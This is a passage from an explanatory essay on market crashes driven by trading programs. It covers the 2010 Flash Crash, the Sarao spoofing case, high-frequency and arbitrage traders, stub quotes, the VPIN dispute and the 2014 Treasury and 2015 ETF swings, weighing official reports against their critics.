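False headlines are harder to guard against. In 2013, a capable program could have noticed that no other news organisation was reporting explosions at the White House, which the press watches closely. In 2025, it could have compared the claim with the recording of Hassett's interview. But both checks take time, and if the news is true, traders who skip them get better prices. The 2025 report was also plausible enough for experienced journalists to repeat it. Even a program that judged it false could have made money by buying at once and selling before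 the denial.

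## The Flash Crash of May 2010: the selling that set it off

The sale that came before the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was deliberate, unlike Citigroup's basket or Everbright's purchases. Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini futures worth about $4.1 billion, and a program sold them as instructed. US regulators concluded that this sale set off the crash. Others have blamed the traders who bought from Waddell, or a man in London who placed orders he meant to cancel.

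### The afternoon of 6 May

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Traders were nervous from the opening because of the European debt crisis, and the price of insurance against a Greek default was rising. The table lists the main events in New York time.

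| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1:00 pm | The euro starts to fall sharply, and automatic pauses in individual New York shares become more frequent |
| 2:30 | The Dow is down about 2.5%; buy offers waiting in the E-mini total $2.65 billion, compared with nearly $6 billion that morning |
| 2:32 | Waddell's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7%, to the day's low |
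| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| About 2:51 | Waddell's program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The E-mini lost more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before the halt. SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, lost more than 6%, as arbitrageurs' trades spread the fall from the futures to the fund. The main indices closed down about 3% on the day, so someone who looked only at closing prices would have seen an ordinary bad day.

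### A program that followed volume

Waddell sold the futures to protect its large portfolio of shares against a further fall. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the market had traded in the previous minute. According to the staffs, the program ignored price and time. Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm and Waddell chose the settings, according to a New York Times story reproduced in the Can Turtles Fly blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), which also includes the official report's summary.

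Tying sales to volume is normally sensible. Heavy trading usually means many people are buying, so the program sells faster when the market can absorb more and slower when it cannot. But volume includes every trade, even those between intermediaries who plan to sell again within seconds.

Suppose long-term investors want to buy 2,000 contracts a minute, and high-frequency traders and other intermediaries account for the rest of the trading.

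| Minute | Contracts traded | Long-term investors buy | Program sells in the next minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 2,000 | 5,400 |

Volume triples because intermediaries are trading with one another, and the program triples its sales even though no new buyer has appeared. In the third minute it sells 3,400 more contracts than long-term investors want to buy. Intermediaries have to buy the extra contracts, and they will soon want to sell them too.

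The program's own sales also add to the volume it follows. If intermediaries resell each contract n times before a long-term investor takes it, one contract from the program adds 1 + n to the volume, and the program then sells another 0.09 × (1 + n) contracts. With three resales this is 0.36 of a contract, and the effect soon dies away. With ten it is 0.99, and the selling almost sustains itself until the order runs out. These figures measure feedback in the quantity sold, not in the price. The calculation assumes that all the resales happen within a minute, so it shows a weakness in the rule but does not reconstruct what happened that afternoon.

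By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. The staffs also counted the trades of everyone who was buying or selling to hold a position, leaving out intermediaries. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the sellers in this group sold more than 80,000 contracts net and the buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of roughly 30,000. Waddell's sales were larger than that gap, so if Waddell had stayed out and everyone else had traded as they did, buying would have slightly exceeded selling.

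This is good evidence that the sale mattered, though some of the buyers probably came in only because the price had dropped. It also shows that much of the selling came from elsewhere. The staffs put the sellers' total at about 15 times its level in the same minutes of the previous three days. Without Waddell's share, it was still about eight times that level.

### Careless or ordinary?

Dave Cummings, owner of the high-frequency trading firm Tradebot, was certain that the seller was incompetent. In an open letter published as The Big Picture's *Waddell Stupidity Caused Crash* (2010), he estimated that Waddell's shareholders had lost about $100 million because a reasonable sale would have got prices 3% higher. That roughly matches the size of the sale, since 3% of $4.1 billion is $123 million. But Cummings was not a neutral judge, because high-frequency firms were the other main candidates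 for blame.

Waddell's earlier trading is better evidence for his view. In the year before the crash, only two one-day selling programs in the E-mini had been as large, and Waddell ran one of them. That time, it combined manual trading with several algorithms that considered price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. In May it sold the same number in about 20 minutes, or about 3,750 a minute compared with fewer than 250 before.

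Waddell could not have repeated the slower sale that afternoon, because it began selling only 88 minutes before the stock market closed at four. But spreading the order evenly over those 88 minutes would have meant selling about 850 contracts a minute, less than a quarter of the actual pace.

Others saw nothing unusual in the trade. Nautilus called the order "large but basically unremarkable" in *Why the Cause of the 2010 Stock Market Flash Crash Really Matters* (2015) and said Waddell had made similar trades for decades. That may be true of the order's purpose, but the earlier sale shows that its pace was new. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, called the orders "legitimate and consistent with market practices". It pointed out that Waddell was hedging part of a $75 billion portfolio and that the orders were 1.3% of the day's volume. CME Group had its market's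 reputation to protect, but regulators had also said in May that they were satisfied the seller was only hedging, as the trade publication FOW reported in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

Trading professionals mostly criticised the algorithm's settings. In The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May*, Alison Crosthwait of the broker Instinet recommended a price limit as "an important layer of intelligence and protection". Steve Wood, a consultant, said a trader who did not know how to use an algorithm properly could cause such a crash. According to the article, both the fund company and its broker would normally have people watching such a sale, ready to react to unusual conditions.

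By the regulators' account, Waddell made a poor choice and its program carried it out correctly. A better setting would probably have helped. For example, a program set to stop once the price had fallen 2% would have left the market before the final 15 seconds of the fall. But in a market with thousands of investors, some will always choose badly on a bad day. ai-CIO, a magazine for institutional investors, noted that critics of the official report were asking what would stop the next clumsy trade from doing the same damage.

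### Did Waddell push the price down?

Nanex, a market-data firm, rejected the official account almost at once. Waddell had given Nanex the records of the sale, which Barclays had certified. Nanex matched the order's 6,438 executions, which averaged about 12 contracts each, against the 147,577 trades in the E-mini at the time. It concluded that the program was "passive", meaning it posted offers to sell and waited for buyers instead of selling to whoever was bidding.

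Nanex also told ai-CIO that most of the selling came after the low and that the program stopped completely when the price dropped sharply. Nanex blamed the firms that had bought from Waddell, saying they sold 2,000 or more contracts at a time as fast as they could.

The claim about timing is right, but it does not contradict the regulators. According to their figures, the program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 during the recovery. It sold about 2,700 a minute as prices fell and about 6,700 a minute as they rose. Less than half of the $4.1 billion was therefore sold before the low, but 35,000 contracts was still a very large sale.

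Passive selling does less harm than aggressive selling because it does not use up the buy orders in the order book. It can still lower the price, since a buyer who takes the program's offer is no longer available to other sellers, who may have to accept less.

The program may not have been purely passive. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), both the official report and a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who also later worked with Waddell's data, describe a program that ignored price, and it reportedly placed aggressive as well as passive orders.

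The hardest point to settle is whether the program reacted to price. CME Group said that Waddell accounted for less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, although the program's target was 9%. Nanex would explain this gap by saying that the program held back as the price fell. Its founder, Eric Scott Hunsader, told The TRADE that the program "definitely takes price into consideration". ai-CIO mentioned a floor price below which the program would not sell.

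But a program that ignored price could also have fallen short of 9%, because its target was based on the previous minute's volume. In the example above, it sells 1,800 contracts during the minute in which the market trades 60,000, a share of only 3%. If volume grows by 80% each minute, the share stays at 5%. A passive program would instead fall short because its offers go unfilled when few people are buying. The low share therefore counts against the claim that the program flooded the market at the worst moment, but it does not prove that Nanex is right about the design.

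CFTC commissioner Chilton told ai-CIO that Waddell's trade was "just one domino", which fell first but no harder than the others. This claim is more modest than the official one because it treats the sale as a trigger and attributes the size of the crash to other causes. But the steep fall began nine minutes after the sale did. Intermediaries may have spent those minutes accumulating contracts they would soon need to sell. Something else could also have happened at about 2:41 to start the steep fall.

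### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, US authorities named a second suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. He was arrested there in April 2015 at their request. The CFTC had filed a complaint against him and his company on 17 April, and the complaint became public four days later, according to CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015). The Justice Department claimed that he had earned $40 million from 2010 to 2014 and had contributed to the crash, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Who Else is to Blame for the Flash Crash?* (2015).

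The charge was spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade with them. A spoofer might post large offers to sell slightly above the current price. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling pressure and lower their prices. The spoofer then buys from them at the lower price and cancels the offers.

Sarao's program typically placed sell orders for 600 contracts at each of four price levels, from the fourth to the seventh best offer, for a total of 2,400. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May his orders put $170 million to more than $200 million of "persistent downward pressure" on the price. For a time they made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders and nearly equalled all buy orders combined.

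Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish how much his spoofing moved the market that afternoon.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the effect using a record of every change to the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini's order book, timed to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, offers to sell heavily outnumbered offers to buy, but only at prices some way from the current one. The four best price levels were fairly balanced. This pattern fits the allegations, but it also appeared on several days in late April and early May when no crash followed.

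They then used data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 to measure how the E-mini's price moved in the five seconds after a change in the balance of orders. An extra 2,400 contracts on the sell side, at the levels Sarao used, was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one percent). The fall on 6 May was about 500 basis points, roughly 37,000 times as large. Without 6 May in the sample, the effect was no longer statistically significant. In a second model, which let prices, trades and waiting orders influence one another for about two minutes, the effect was at most 0.02 basis points.

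These tests are strong evidence against a quick, direct effect but weaker evidence against a slow one, because they follow prices for two minutes at most and the CFTC described persistent pressure. Buyers who watched a lopsided order book for an hour might gradually have lost interest. The tests also rely mostly on ordinary days, and the same orders could matter more when few buyers are left. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that some programs may have looked for imbalances deep in the order book and driven other traders away, and that nobody can now rule this out. But an effect thousands of times larger than the measured one would need better support than the fact that the orders and the crash fell on the same day.

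They add that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash even if his orders were necessary for it. According to the government, he had spoofed on many other days, and no remotely similar fall occurred on any of them.

### The rival triggers compared

Aldrich and colleagues found that the official explanation, a stressed market combined with Waddell's sale, was sufficient to account for the data. Stress alone seems not to have been enough. They compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, another very stressful day, when the Chicago exchange handled a record number of messages. Volatility and trading rates were similar on both days until the early afternoon, but trading in August stayed orderly. Comparing 6 May with a single day cannot isolate the effect of the sale, because many other things also differed, but it does show that a market under great stress does not always crash.

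Aldrich and colleagues also identified a new possible cause, late reports of off-exchange trades in SPY. These trades made up almost a fifth of the fund's volume that day. From 2:42:45, some reports of them arrived later and later, without a label to mark them as old. Programs reading the public feed would have received prices that jumped back and forth between current and outdated values. The late reports began to carry a label at 2:46:18, when the delay reached the 90 seconds at which the rules required one. Across the day, Aldrich and colleagues counted 878 quarter-second intervals in which reported prices differed by more than 50 cents, while no other day in their sample had more than one.

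Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the delays helped cause the crash or merely resulted from it. The delays can't have started the steep fall, which began more than a minute before them, but they could have amplified it by frightening buyers away. Aldrich and colleagues also found that prices kept falling after the five-second halt and turned about 15 seconds later, when the faulty reports also paused. This casts some doubt on the official report's conclusion that the halt stopped the fall.

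Aldrich and colleagues built a simulated market to examine Waddell's role. Two high-frequency programs sell when the price has just fallen and buy when it has just risen, while a third trader, representing everyone else, acts at random. Each run represents about 17 minutes, and any price move of more than 5% within a minute, up or down, counts as a crash. They ran each setting 100 times, first with the third trader's orders evenly split between buying and selling, and then with 54% of them sell orders, to imitate Waddell's sale.

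| Chance that "everyone else" acts at each step | Runs with a crash, balanced orders | Runs with a crash, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% |

Extra selling made crashes more common at almost every setting, but the mix of traders made a larger difference, and many runs crashed with no extra selling. The model is deliberately crude, and its high-frequency programs chase the price because the researchers wrote them that way. It shows only that the official story could have happened. A similar amount of selling by anyone other than Waddell would have had the same effect on the simulated market.

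## The Flash Crash of May 2010: how other traders deepened the fall

In the 13 minutes before the E-mini's low on 6 May 2010, long-term investors, including Waddell & Reed, sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Other traders had to buy the extra contracts, at least for a while, and what they did next pushed prices down further, first in the E-mini and then in individual shares.

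| Trader | What it saw | Its rule | What it did | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trader in the E-mini | Its holdings growing while the price fell | Keep holdings small | Resold within minutes or seconds | Lowered the E-mini |
| Cross-market arbitrageur | The E-mini cheaper than the matching shares | Buy the cheap one, sell the dear one | Bought E-minis, sold funds and shares | Supported the E-mini, lowered shares |
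| Market maker in individual shares | A sudden fall and prices it could not verify | Pause after a large move | Withdrew its offers | Emptied order books |
| Investor with a stop order | A price below the set level | Sell at whatever price is available | Sold into empty order books | Produced absurd prices |

### Sixteen accounts that kept their holdings small

The best evidence on the first group comes from Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*. They used the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the accounts on both sides of each trade. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors. The official report drew on an early version of their study, so the report and the study are not independent.

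The researchers looked for intermediaries among the more than 15,000 accounts that traded in those four days. Intermediaries buy and sell all day without building up a large position. An account qualified if its end-of-day position averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume and its holdings during the day typically stayed within 0.5% of volume of that end-of-day level. For an account trading 100,000 contracts a day, those limits are 5,000 and 500 contracts. The researchers applied this test only to 3–5 May, so an account's behaviour in the crash could not affect its classification.

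They sorted the accounts as follows:

- high-frequency traders: the 16 intermediaries that traded most often;
- market makers: the other intermediaries, about 189 of them active on an average day;
- fundamental buyers and sellers: accounts whose net purchases or sales for the day came to at least 15% of their volume;
- small traders: accounts that traded fewer than ten contracts in a day;
- opportunistic traders: everyone else, probably including many arbitrageurs.

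The 16 high-frequency accounts did 34% of all trading on the three earlier days and 29% on 6 May, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The market makers' holdings never exceeded 1,500. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while Waddell wanted to sell 75,000.

According to the official report's summary, which Can Turtles Fly reproduces, long-term buyers responded to the lower prices by buying about ten times as much as in the same minutes of the previous three days. This still left a gap of 30,000 contracts, at least five times what the intermediaries were willing to hold.

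The high-frequency traders bought at first and built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them at whatever price buyers were offering, and the price fell by about 3%. They sold far fewer contracts than Waddell's 35,000, but they sold when few buyers were left. The market makers, by contrast, kept the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the exchange halted trading at 2:45:28.

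### Did these firms change their behaviour?

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared each group's holdings with the price, second by second. On the three earlier days, market makers tended to buy in the same second that the price fell, which cushions the drop. High-frequency traders tended to sell as the price fell and for a few seconds afterwards. They tended to switch to buying only after about ten seconds.

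The researchers explain this by speed. When bad news arrives, a fast firm can sell to a buyer who is still offering the old price before that offer disappears, then buy back at a lower price. Just before the best buying price dropped, as the last offers at the old price were being taken, high-frequency traders accounted for 55% of the aggressive selling, compared with 34% in general. At the new price their share was only 15%.

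The researchers then tested whether these relationships had changed between 2:32 and the halt. They found almost no change for high-frequency traders, so the 16 fastest accounts seem to have traded on 6 May much as they did on any other day. The market makers' relationship did change, as one would expect of firms that were reaching their limits or leaving the market.

That finding means they didn't panic, but they may still have deepened the fall. A firm's usual selling into a falling price has little effect when thousands of buy offers are waiting, but it moves the price much further when the order book is nearly empty. The researchers saw signs of this on 6 May, when prices appeared to respond more strongly and for longer after high-frequency traders sold.

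The test also has limits. It treats more than 13 minutes as a single period, so it could easily miss a change of behaviour in the last 15 seconds. The data include trades but not unfilled orders, so they don't show whether a firm cancelled its buy offers, which can deepen a fall as much as selling does.

The study's emphasis changed between versions. The 2011 version concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the heavy selling. The 2014 version said these traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The published abstract mentions only that their trading pattern did not change. These statements are compatible, because traders can make a fall worse by following their usual rules.

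### The "hot potato" seconds

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The official summary calls this a "hot potato" effect because the firms were quickly passing the same positions to one another.

Suppose a long-term investor sells 100 contracts to firm A. Firm A wants to hold fewer, so it sells them to B, which sells them to C, which sells them to D. The exchange records a volume of 400 contracts, although these are the same 100 contracts sold four times, and D is already looking for a buyer. If each resale uses up the last offer to buy at a price, it also lowers the price by one tick, the smallest step the exchange allows. In those 15 seconds the E-mini fell by about 70 ticks.

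Joe Saluzzi of the broker Themis Trading said in Euromoney's *Securities trading* that back-and-forth selling creates "an illusion of a liquid market". Waddell's program tied its sales to volume, so such trading could raise its sales target. The final burst of 27,000 contracts could have had only a limited effect, because at 9% of volume it would have added at most about 2,400 contracts to the target for the following minute, and the halt came one second after the burst. The trading between 2:41 and 2:44 is more likely to have mattered. High-frequency traders handled nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, which could have raised the target by up to 12,600. The true effect was smaller, because the program was selling less than its target at the time.

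High-frequency traders bought slightly more contracts than they sold in these seconds, so they were not dumping them overall. The drop in waiting buy offers was more striking. By 2:45:28 they covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Without new buyers, someone selling at the average pace of Waddell's program before the low would have used them up in about 23 seconds. The account-level data cover only completed trades, so they cannot show whose offers had gone.

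### Arbitrageurs and the broken link

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that opportunistic traders bought most of the contracts that the intermediaries would not hold, probably while selling shares at the same time. If these traders bought just over half of the 30,000 contracts and matched each one with a sale of shares, they sold more than $800 million of shares in 13 minutes. This figure is rough because some of them may have been betting on a recovery without selling any shares.

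An arbitrageur who buys an index future at 1,080 and sells the matching shares at 1,085 locks in a profit of five points, whatever the market does next. The purchase weakens the feedback pushing down the E-mini, but the sale amplifies the fall in the share market. Until 2:44 this link between the two markets seems to have worked much as usual, and SPY fell by about 3%, like the E-mini.

Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that arbitrage between markets began to fail during the crash. In their account, when arbitrageurs stop trading between markets, a large seller can reach only the buyers in the market where the order is. Those few buyers must absorb a sale that buyers in many markets could have shared, so they demand a much lower price.

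Menkveld and Yueshen summarised their evidence, which they call "suggestive", in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Just before the crash, prices for the same stock began to differ between trading venues, and the stocks whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. This comparison between stocks is better evidence than a coincidence in the timing of the whole crash. But a stock with few waiting offers might both lose its arbitrageurs early and crash early, without one causing the other.

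The official figures partly support this. At 2:45:28 buyers in SPY were still offering to take about 600,000 shares, equal to roughly 1,200 E-minis. That was a quarter of the fund's depth at the opening, whereas the E-mini's depth had fallen to less than 1% of its opening level. A seller in Chicago who could reach buyers in both markets could have sold about 2,250 contracts, roughly twice as many as in the E-mini alone. That was still very little compared with the order Waddell was working through, so reconnecting these two markets would not have been enough. Access to the buyers of 500 separate companies' shares would have mattered more, but many of those buyers were about to leave the market.

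Chilton blamed the links between markets, while Menkveld and Yueshen blame the breakdown of those links. Both explanations can be right, but for different minutes of the crash. Arbitrage first spread the fall to shares, and when it broke down, sellers had too few buyers. Cutting the link at 2:41 would have protected shares for a time, but the E-mini would have fallen further.

### Market makers leave individual shares

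At about 2:45, as the E-mini reached its low, a second crisis began in individual shares and exchange-traded funds. The official summary's account of it is based on interviews with large trading firms. Many market makers had set their programs to pause when prices moved past a threshold, so that staff could check whether it was safe to continue. The sudden fall triggered these pauses at many firms at once.

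The people deciding whether to resume trading worried that the prices might be data errors, that their losses and positions might exceed their firms' limits, and that their systems might not cope with the volume, which had risen nearly tenfold in many securities. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't yet heard about.

They also worried that the exchanges would later cancel some trades. Suppose a market maker buys a share that was worth $40 for $15 on one exchange and sells it on another for $38, expecting a profit of $23. If the first exchange cancels the purchase and the second lets the sale stand, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own and may have to buy it back at $40. This risk is greatest for the best bargains, so it discourages firms from buying when buyers are most needed.

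Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual securities. High-frequency traders in shares were net sellers during the fall, and some later reduced or stopped trading.

Small investors' orders made the shortage worse. On a normal day, specialised firms fill many of these orders themselves instead of sending them to an exchange. That afternoon, many of these firms sent most or all of the orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few remaining offers to trade. The fall also triggered investors' stop orders, which added to the selling.

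Some of these sellers ended up trading against stub quotes, which were placeholder prices at which nobody expected to trade. A market maker required to quote prices continuously could meet that duty with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. The table shows an invented order book before and after market makers withdraw.

| Price offered | Shares wanted before | Shares wanted after |
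|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | 500 | 0 |
| $39.90 | 300 | 100 |
| $39.50 | 400 | 0 |
| $0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Someone who sells 300 shares at whatever price is available receives $12,000 in the first case. In the second, 100 shares sell for $39.90 each and the other 200 for a cent each, for a total of $3,992.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors' orders, and the securities included many exchange-traded funds. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel all these trades. More than 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded in those 20 minutes still changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

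After 2:45 the E-mini and SPY were already recovering, yet some individual shares and funds kept falling to extreme prices. A lack of buyers in each of those securities explains this more easily than heavy selling of the whole market.

SPY fell by just over 6%. If 6% was the first move for a typical share, then a share that lost 60% fell ten times as far, which corresponds to a feedback gain of 0.9 in the formula. Part of the 6% was itself due to reactions, so this gain covers only the extra amplification in that one share. The formula doesn't apply to a share that traded at a cent, because there were no ordinary buyers left whose reactions it could describe.

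### Did one-sided trading give a warning?

In *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011) proposed a measure called VPIN (volume-synchronized probability of informed trading) as an early sign of market makers withdrawing. They reported that it had reached abnormal levels in the hours before the crash.

Market makers can lose money to traders who know something they do not. When nearly everyone wants to sell, market makers may suspect that the sellers are well informed, and withdraw from the market. Easley and colleagues call such trading "toxic".

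VPIN divides trading into buckets of equal volume, so it updates faster when the market is busy. Within each bucket, it estimates how much of the volume was initiated by buyers and how much by sellers. Its value is the sum of the gaps between the two over recent buckets, divided by those buckets' total volume.

| Bucket of 10,000 contracts | Buying | Selling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
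| 2 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |

Here the gaps total 13,000 out of 30,000 contracts, a reading of 0.43. Perfectly balanced trading would give 0 and completely one-sided trading 1.

The difficult step is separating buying from selling. In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), the same researchers introduced a method that uses price changes to classify trades in bulk. If the price drops while a batch of contracts trades, the method counts most of that batch as selling.

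Andersen and Bondarenko disputed nearly every part of the claim in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They found that VPIN was a poor predictor of short-run volatility and that it reached its all-time high after the crash. Easley and colleagues (2014) replied that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate and an analysis they had never performed. They also said that independent research supported their work.

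In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), Andersen and Bondarenko answered that the way VPIN is calculated ties it to trading volume and volatility, so a turbulent market tends to produce a high reading whatever market makers suspect about the sellers. When Andersen and Bondarenko controlled for current volume and volatility, VPIN added nothing to a forecast of future volatility, and it did not reach an unusual extreme before the crash.

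Andersen and Bondarenko have the better argument on the main point. Anyone watching the market on 6 May could see that it was volatile and busy, so a useful warning signal has to provide information beyond that. They concede that the exact relationship depends on how one calculates VPIN, so a better version may be possible. But a single crash could not show that such a version works, because the signal might also go off on many quiet afternoons, and people would soon ignore it.

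### Sound reactions and real defects

The crash did involve real defects, the clearest of which was delayed price data. ForexLive (2010) reported that for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late, or more. A quote 20 seconds old would not have reflected any of the E-mini's final 1.7% drop. Market makers who distrusted their data had good reason to, and arbitrageurs comparing prices between exchanges could have mistaken a delay for a chance to profit.

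Fixing these delays would almost certainly not have prevented the crash in the E-mini, which began its steep fall three minutes before them. The same is true of the late reports of SPY trades that Aldrich and colleagues found. Accurate quotes might have kept some market makers trading in individual shares or brought them back sooner, but nobody can say how many, because firms gave several other reasons for leaving.

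Stub quotes came from a different kind of defect, a weakness in the rules, which required firms to quote a price but allowed one that no sensible person would accept. The programs that placed the quotes worked as their owners wished. Without stub quotes, an order to sell at any price would have gone unfilled or waited for a real buyer. That would have prevented the one-cent trades, but it would not have brought back the missing buyers or stopped the fall in the main indices.

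The fall in the indices would very probably have happened even if every program had worked as its owner intended. The high-frequency traders' limit of about 4,000 contracts averages 250 for each of the 16 accounts. An account holding 250 contracts through the last 15 seconds before the halt would have lost about $225,000. It had no duty to hold them and no reason to think that others would hold theirs, so selling was prudent. An arbitrageur who bought futures and sold shares was earning a profit at little risk, and a market maker who paused on doubtful prices was following a rule that risk managers would approve.

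These rules were arguably sound only by a narrow standard, because a firm that designs an automatic pause should consider that its competitors probably have one too, and that its program may stop when everyone else's does. But a firm that stayed in the market while the others left would have gained little. It would have become the main buyer for everyone who wanted to sell, at a time when prices were unreliable and an exchange might cancel its best trades.

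The delayed quotes were also partly linked to these reactions. The New York Stock Exchange was handling record quotation traffic that day, and much of the surge came from traders responding to the fall. The exchange owned the system and could have given it more capacity, just as Nasdaq could have changed the program that failed at Facebook's opening two years later. But the New York exchange would first have had to guess how much traffic thousands of other firms' programs would produce when they all reacted at once.

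## Later crashes in bonds, currencies, funds and crypto

In the May 2010 crash, traders following sensible rules deepened the fall after a large deliberate sale. Similar reactions enlarged five later crashes, in US government bonds, exchange-traded funds, the pound, the yen and cryptocurrencies. Nobody has shown that a software fault or a mistaken order started any of these five, but investigators could not always rule one out. In at least two, badly designed exchange rules added to the damage.

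### US government bonds, 15 October 2014

The market for US government bonds, or Treasuries, is the most liquid of its kind in the world. Traders follow it through the yield, which is the yearly return to someone who buys a bond at today's price. The yield falls when the price rises. Shortly after 9:33 that morning, the yield on the ten-year bond dropped from 2.02% to 1.86% in just over six minutes. Five minutes later it was back at 1.99%. The drop corresponds to a price rise of about 1.4%, an extraordinary move for this bond, though it would be unremarkable for a share.

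Staff of the U.S. Treasury and four other agencies (2015) reconstructed the morning from firms' individual orders and trades and compared them with those on 16 other days. Over the whole day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, and there was major policy news on all three.

The only notable news on 15 October was the 8:30 retail sales report, which was slightly weaker than economists had forecast. Based on the previous two years, a surprise of that size should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 points, but the yield fell by 0.11 points in 25 minutes. If the first move was 0.02 points and reactions to it produced the rest, the feedback gain was about 0.8. This estimate is probably too high, because investors were already worried about growth in Europe and may have taken the sales figure more seriously than usual.

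The sales figure cannot explain the swing an hour later, when there was no news. The staff looked for an exceptionally large trade, which might have pointed to a typing error, a system fault or a firm in distress, and found none. The largest purchases near the start were for 3,000 and 2,100 futures contracts, covering bonds with a face value of $300 million and $210 million. Trades of that size are common and usually move the price very little. But that morning the order book held only about a fifth of its usual depth, and new offers did not fully replace the ones these purchases used up.

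Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by program, accounted for more than half of the day's volume and for 73.5% of trading in the ten-year bond while its price was rising sharply. Some of their programs kept posting offers throughout, which probably explains why the price moved in small steps without jumping. Others bought aggressively as the price rose and sold as it fell. The staff found that these buyers were mostly not hedging bonds they had just sold as market makers, since the purchases added to positions the firms already held.

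The aggressive programs therefore amplified the move. Liquidity also shrank because the trading firms offered smaller quantities and banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, at times offering no bonds for sale. Each step limited the risk of the firm that took it.

The U.S. Treasury report also describes two oddities and leaves open whether either contributed. First, programs within some firms traded with each other. Self-trading made up 14.9% of volume in the ten-year bond during the price rise, compared with 5.6% on the other days, and accounted for nearly a fifth of the excess of aggressive buying. Self-trading is an interaction effect within a single firm, which the firm could remove, as Knight could have removed its old code. Second, a few firms that traded very little cancelled so many orders priced far from the market that the futures exchange briefly slowed down.

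Traders on the futures exchange can see only the ten best price levels on each side of the order book. At about 9:39 the price rose far enough to bring some large, older sell orders into view, and it began to fall at around the same moment. Most of those orders never traded. If programs sold because they saw them, then reactions ended the swing as well as enlarging it, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

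Nobody has identified the trigger, and it may lie in trading that the data don't cover. The data omit banks' trades with their own customers and trading in interest-rate swaps and options, two closely related markets. A mistaken order could have begun in one of those, but it would have had to reach the bond market through other traders' reactions, because no outsized order appears in the bond market data.

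### Exchange-traded funds, 24 August 2015

An exchange-traded fund trades like a share but holds a collection of other shares. Arbitrageurs keep its price close to the value of those holdings, but only while they have current prices for the holdings and can trade them and the fund at the same time.

On Monday 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility* reports that more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies reached lows at least 10% below Friday's close within 15 minutes. SPY, the large S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2% down, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40, according to the note's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. A smaller fund holding the same shares, iShares Core S&P 500, lost about a quarter of its value before recovering. Since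 both funds owned the same companies, news about those companies cannot explain the difference.

Selling was heavy and buyers were scarce. In the opening minutes, trading in exchange-traded products ran at several times its usual level, while the number of waiting orders near the current price was more than 90% below normal. Several safeguards then made it harder for arbitrageurs to bring prices back into line:

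- The futures exchange paused the E-mini from 9:25 to 9:30 because it had fallen 5%, which removed the main guide to share prices just before the opening.
- The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days. By 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, although their shares were trading elsewhere.
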